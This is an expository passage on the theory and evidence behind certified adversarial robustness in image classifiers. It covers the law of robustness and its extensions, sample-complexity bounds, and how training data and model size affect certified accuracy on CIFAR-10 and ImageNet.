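The proof starts with one fixed function and random labels of +1 and −1. To fit the labels, the function must equal 1 on about half of the inputs and −1 on the others. Isoperimetry makes at least one of these values rare, with probability about exp(−d/L²) per input. The function therefore fits all n examples with probability about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinct functions, again ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. The chance that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless p is at least nd/L².

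For CIFAR-10, n is 50,000 and d is 3,072, so nd is about 154 million. The law's standard examples have inputs of typical length 1, but a CIFAR-10 image is typically about 14 from the average image, assuming each colour value has a standard deviation of 0.25. With labels of ±1, a certified radius of 1/L in the law's units is therefore about 14/L in the usual units. The table gives orders of magnitude, ignoring constants and logarithms.

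| Parameters | Smallest L the law allows | Largest certified radius in the usual units |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 55 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 million | 10 | 1.4 |
| 154 million | 1 | 14 |

By this rough calculation, the law wouldn't prevent even a model with 50,000 parameters from reaching the benchmark radius of 36/255 (about 0.141). It requires tens of millions of parameters only for radii comparable to the distances between images. CIFAR-10 images also vary mostly along a few directions, so their effective dimension is lower than 3,072, which weakens the bound further. The law therefore doesn't explain why networks with tens of millions of parameters fall short at the benchmark radius. This agrees with Prach and Lampert's finding that 1-Lipschitz networks can fit the whole CIFAR-10 training set with large margins.

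The law is close to the best possible for a function that only has to fit its training data. Bubeck and Sellke describe a function with n(d + 1) parameters that stores every training input with its label and places a smooth bump of the right height on each input. If the inputs are far enough apart, its Lipschitz constant stays bounded. But the function is zero away from the training inputs, so it is not useful on new ones. Having enough parameters for a smooth fit therefore doesn't guarantee learning a smooth classifier that generalises.

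Bubeck and Sellke also applied the law to ImageNet, in a discussion they call highly speculative. They guessed that a good robust model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robust networks at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. They assumed 14 million images and an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude below the 200,000 numbers in each image. The usual benchmark has only 1.28 million training images, which would reduce the estimate to roughly 1 to 10 billion parameters. The largest LipNeXt has two billion and still certifies only 22.4% of images at radius 1. Either the guess about the effective dimension is too low, or something other than size limits the network's certified accuracy.

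### Changing the assumptions of the law

The factor d in the law comes from assuming isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) allows any distribution of inputs in a bounded space and derives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of order √(n/p). A smooth fit may then take only about as many parameters as examples. Real images don't satisfy isoperimetry exactly, so fitting them smoothly could require anywhere from n to nd parameters, or fewer than n if the labels have little noise.

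Wu, Huang and Zhang also prove that the Lipschitz constant of a model that fits noisy labels is at least of order n^(1/d), however many parameters it has. As more inputs fill the same space, they lie closer together, and some close neighbours will have different noisy labels. They call this the curse of big data and suggest that shrinking a training set that is very large for its dimension may help. The effect is negligible for images. With 50,000 examples and 3,072 dimensions, n^(1/d) is 1.004. Even with Prach and Lampert's estimate of 28 effective dimensions for CIFAR-10, doubling the data raises this bound by only 2.5%.

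The original bound also depends on its assumption that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) considers inputs with heavier tails than isoperimetry permits. The original bound still holds if p, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, is at most about 61n. For larger models the bound can fall to order n√d/p, and Peter constructs distributions for which it does. A smooth fit might then need only about n√d parameters instead of nd.

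The limit on the size of the weights is necessary for some networks, since Bubeck and Sellke found three-layer networks with huge weights that violate the law. Two-layer networks don't need it. In *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, Shmalo (2026) proves that a ReLU network with m hidden units must have a Lipschitz constant of order at least √(n/m), up to a logarithmic factor, whatever its weights. The key step is showing that the bends made by different units can't cancel each other everywhere, so a large weight on one bend makes the whole function steep. Shmalo also constructs a network with 2n units that fits well-separated, high-dimensional data with a bounded constant.

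A large model may still not be robust. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues (2023) on two simplified kinds of network. One stayed non-robust at every size, while the other became robust once it had about nd parameters. The law also applies only to models that fit noise. Bubeck and Sellke note that training could avoid fitting noise by stopping once the error reaches the noise level, and they cite experiments in which early stopping helped.

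### Why robust learning can take more examples

The law of robustness concerns the training data, whereas the accuracy gap in current networks appears on test images. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, prove that robust accuracy on new inputs can require many more training examples than clean accuracy. They study two Gaussian classes in d dimensions with opposite means, θ and −θ. The length of θ is √d, so its coordinates are typically about 1 in size, while the noise in each coordinate of an example has a standard deviation of up to order d^(1/4).

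One training example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. If an attacker can change every coordinate by ε, a robust classifier needs about

ε²√d

examples, up to constants and a logarithmic factor. With fewer than that, the expected robust accuracy of every learning algorithm is about 50% at best, which a classifier could achieve by always giving the same answer.

Suppose d is 3,072, the coordinates of θ are all +1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 4. A learner multiplies its single training example by that example's label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. Each weight equals a coordinate of θ plus noise whose standard deviation is four times the coordinate's size. When the classifier scores a new input, the noise mostly cancels over the 3,072 terms, and the classifier is right about 99.9% of the time.

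The attacker can choose the sign of each change to do the most harm, so the changes add up instead of canceling, and they lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For ε = 0.5 this is about 5,100, which is more than the average score of 3,072, so robust accuracy falls to about 2%. If the learner averages 16 examples, the noise in the weights shrinks to a standard deviation of 1. The same attack then lowers the score by about 1,800, and the classifier is still correct nearly every time.

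The single-example classifier is overly sensitive because it fits noise as if it were signal. As the sensitivity view predicts, this excess sensitivity serves no purpose, but capping the Lipschitz constant would not fix the problem, because the lower bound applies to every learning algorithm, including one that returns only smooth functions. Only more information about θ can show which weights are reliable.

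The number of examples needed depends heavily on the data. In a second model by Schmidt and colleagues, every coordinate is +1 or −1 and matches the class label slightly more than half the time. As before, one example gives good clean accuracy, but linear classifiers need many more for robustness. A classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1, however, undoes any change smaller than 1, so it is robust after a single example. Rounding is infinitely steep at zero, but this doesn't hurt robustness because the data are never near zero.

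Their experiments showed the same difference. Adding a rounding-like first layer greatly reduced the number of examples a network needed for robustness on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, but had no significant effect on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than accuracy under attack did.

The extra examples don't all need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the robust error into one part that measures accuracy and another that measures whether predictions stay the same under attack. The second part doesn't depend on the true label, so training on unlabelled images can reduce it. Zhai and colleagues prove that, for a Gaussian problem like the one Schmidt and colleagues studied, robust learning takes hardly more labelled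 data than ordinary learning if enough unlabelled data are available. Training with unlabelled images also improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

More data doesn't help in every model, however. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, studied how training set size affects a robust model's accuracy on unperturbed data and found cases in which extra examples reduced it. They also cite a proof by Chen and colleagues that more data can widen the gap between a robust model and an ordinary one. It is therefore important to measure the effect of data on actual images.

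### An easy problem with no learnable robust solution

The difference between ordinary and robust learning can be far larger than in the Gaussian model. Prach and Lampert prove that, for a training set of any size, there are problems in which a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate classifier is trivial to learn, but every learning algorithm has a robust accuracy below 51% on average.

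The construction assigns a class at random, in advance, to each corner of a hypercube. All but one of the input's d coordinates are +1 or −1, chosen at random, and together they pick out a corner. The last coordinate is a small number, +δ or −δ, whose sign gives the class. An ordinary classifier can be right every time by reading only that sign.

A robust classifier can't rely on the last coordinate, because a perturbation of size δ can set it to zero. It has to find the class from the corner. A classifier that stores the whole table can round each large coordinate to +1 or −1 and look up the class, which makes it robust to any perturbation smaller than 1. But a learner has only the corners in its training set, and the classes of those corners can't be used to predict the classes of the others.

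For 50,000 training examples, Prach and Lampert choose d = 23, which gives 2²² (about 4.2 million) corners, so the examples cover at most 1.2% of them. Once the attacker has removed the last coordinate, the learner can only guess on corners not in the training set, so its average robust accuracy is at most 50.6%. Each additional coordinate doubles the number of corners, so the number of examples needed grows exponentially with d.

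This problem satisfies Yang and colleagues' condition. Inputs of different classes differ by 2 in at least one large coordinate, so the distance-based scores are smooth, accurate and robust. Computing those scores requires knowing the class of every corner, and no realistic training set includes every corner. The existence of a smooth classifier therefore doesn't imply that anyone can learn it. A Lipschitz bound would stop the learner from using the last coordinate with a large margin, but would provide no information about the unseen corners.

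Wu, Huang and Zhang prove that, for some distributions, algorithms that always return a function with a given Lipschitz constant also need exponentially many examples to predict well. Under fairly general conditions, exponentially many examples are enough, because a nearest-neighbour classifier becomes robust once nearly every new input has a training example close to it. Prach and Lampert estimate that CIFAR-10 would need at least 10³¹ images to bring the typical nearest neighbour within a Euclidean distance of about 1.

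Real images are much easier than random corners, because similar images usually belong to the same class. The theorem shows only how bad the problem can get. CIFAR-10 does share part of the structure, with low-variance directions that predict the class well and high-variance ones that generalise poorly. With more data, a network might learn to get from the high-variance directions what it now gets from the low-variance ones.

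### What happens with more images?

Prach and Lampert trained networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10 to see how much data matters in practice. They made proportionally more passes through the smaller subsets, so every network received the same amount of computation. Each doubling of the training set raised certified robust accuracy at 36/255 by about five percentage points. Results on MNIST and CIFAR-100 fitted the same general pattern, in which accuracy grows slowly near chance level, rises steadily in the middle and flattens towards 100%.

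Extra computation alone helped much less. Longer training on the same images improved certified accuracy at first, but the gains leveled off. After long enough training, a fully connected 1-Lipschitz network did about as well as a convolutional one, even though convolution helps greatly in ordinary image classification.

With all 50,000 images, the 1-Lipschitz network reached a CRA of 62%, compared with 94% clean accuracy for an ordinary network. If CRA kept rising five points with each doubling of the training data, reaching 94% would take more than six doublings, or over four million images. The real number is probably higher, because the gains must shrink as CRA approaches 100%.

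Researchers don't have four million more labelled photographs like those in CIFAR-10, so they use generated images. Prach and Lampert trained on up to a million of them and found that the upward trend continued. The gains eventually diminished for 1-Lipschitz networks of fixed size, but they estimate that randomized smoothing kept improving. They suggest that the lower quality of the generated images may account for some of the slowdown.

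Hu and colleagues' LipNeXt results allow a more direct comparison of data and size. The table shows how many percentage points each change added.

| Change to LipNeXt | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | CIFAR-10: CRA at 36/255 | CIFAR-10: CRA at 108/255 | CIFAR-100: CRA at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 to 256 million parameters, no generated data | +3.5 | +2.0 | −2.6 | +2.8 |
| Generated data added at 256 million parameters | +3.2 | +6.0 | +11.6 | +7.1 |
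| 256 to 512 million parameters, with generated data | +4.5 | +2.5 | +0.9 | +4.0 |

Generated data did more for certified accuracy than either increase in size, especially at the larger radius. Size mattered more for clean accuracy.

The generator learned from the same 50,000 training images as the classifier. Unlike new photographs, its images added no new information about cats or dogs, apart from what came from the outside data used to filter them. They presented what the generator had inferred from the training images in a form the classifier could use. The apparent shortage of data is therefore partly a failure to extract enough from the existing data, and a better training method might achieve the same gain without a generator.

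Yang and colleagues found further evidence of this in networks without a Lipschitz cap. They added dropout to TRADES, which penalises changes in the output under attack, and used no extra images. On SVHN, with one setting of the penalty, accuracy under attack rose from 54.4% to 62.4%, and the gap between training and test accuracy under attack fell from 33 points to 8. On CIFAR-10, the best accuracy under attack rose from 48.6% to 52.3%, but a gap of 26 points remained. Better regularisation can therefore make up for some of the missing data, though it made up for less on CIFAR-10, the harder problem.

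On ImageNet, the relative importance of data and size is less clear. Generated images raised BRONet's CRA at 36/255 by 3.1 points, to 40.7%, with no change in size, whereas doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters added 0.9 points. But the smaller LipNeXt, with about twelve times as many parameters as BRONet, reached almost the same CRA, 40.3%, without generated images. Its different design may explain some of that. Varying the number of real images and the size of one network independently would separate the two effects.

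For adversarial training under the maximum-coordinate distance, Prach and Lampert cite a 2024 scaling study by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and Kailkhura, which concluded that matching human performance on CIFAR-10 with the methods of the time would take far more computation than training the large language models of that period. Such extrapolations assume that the methods stay the same. Between 2023 and 2026, changes in architecture and size together raised the best CRA on CIFAR-10 without generated data from 69.8% to 73.2%, a smaller gain than Prach and Lampert's networks got from doubling the training set once.
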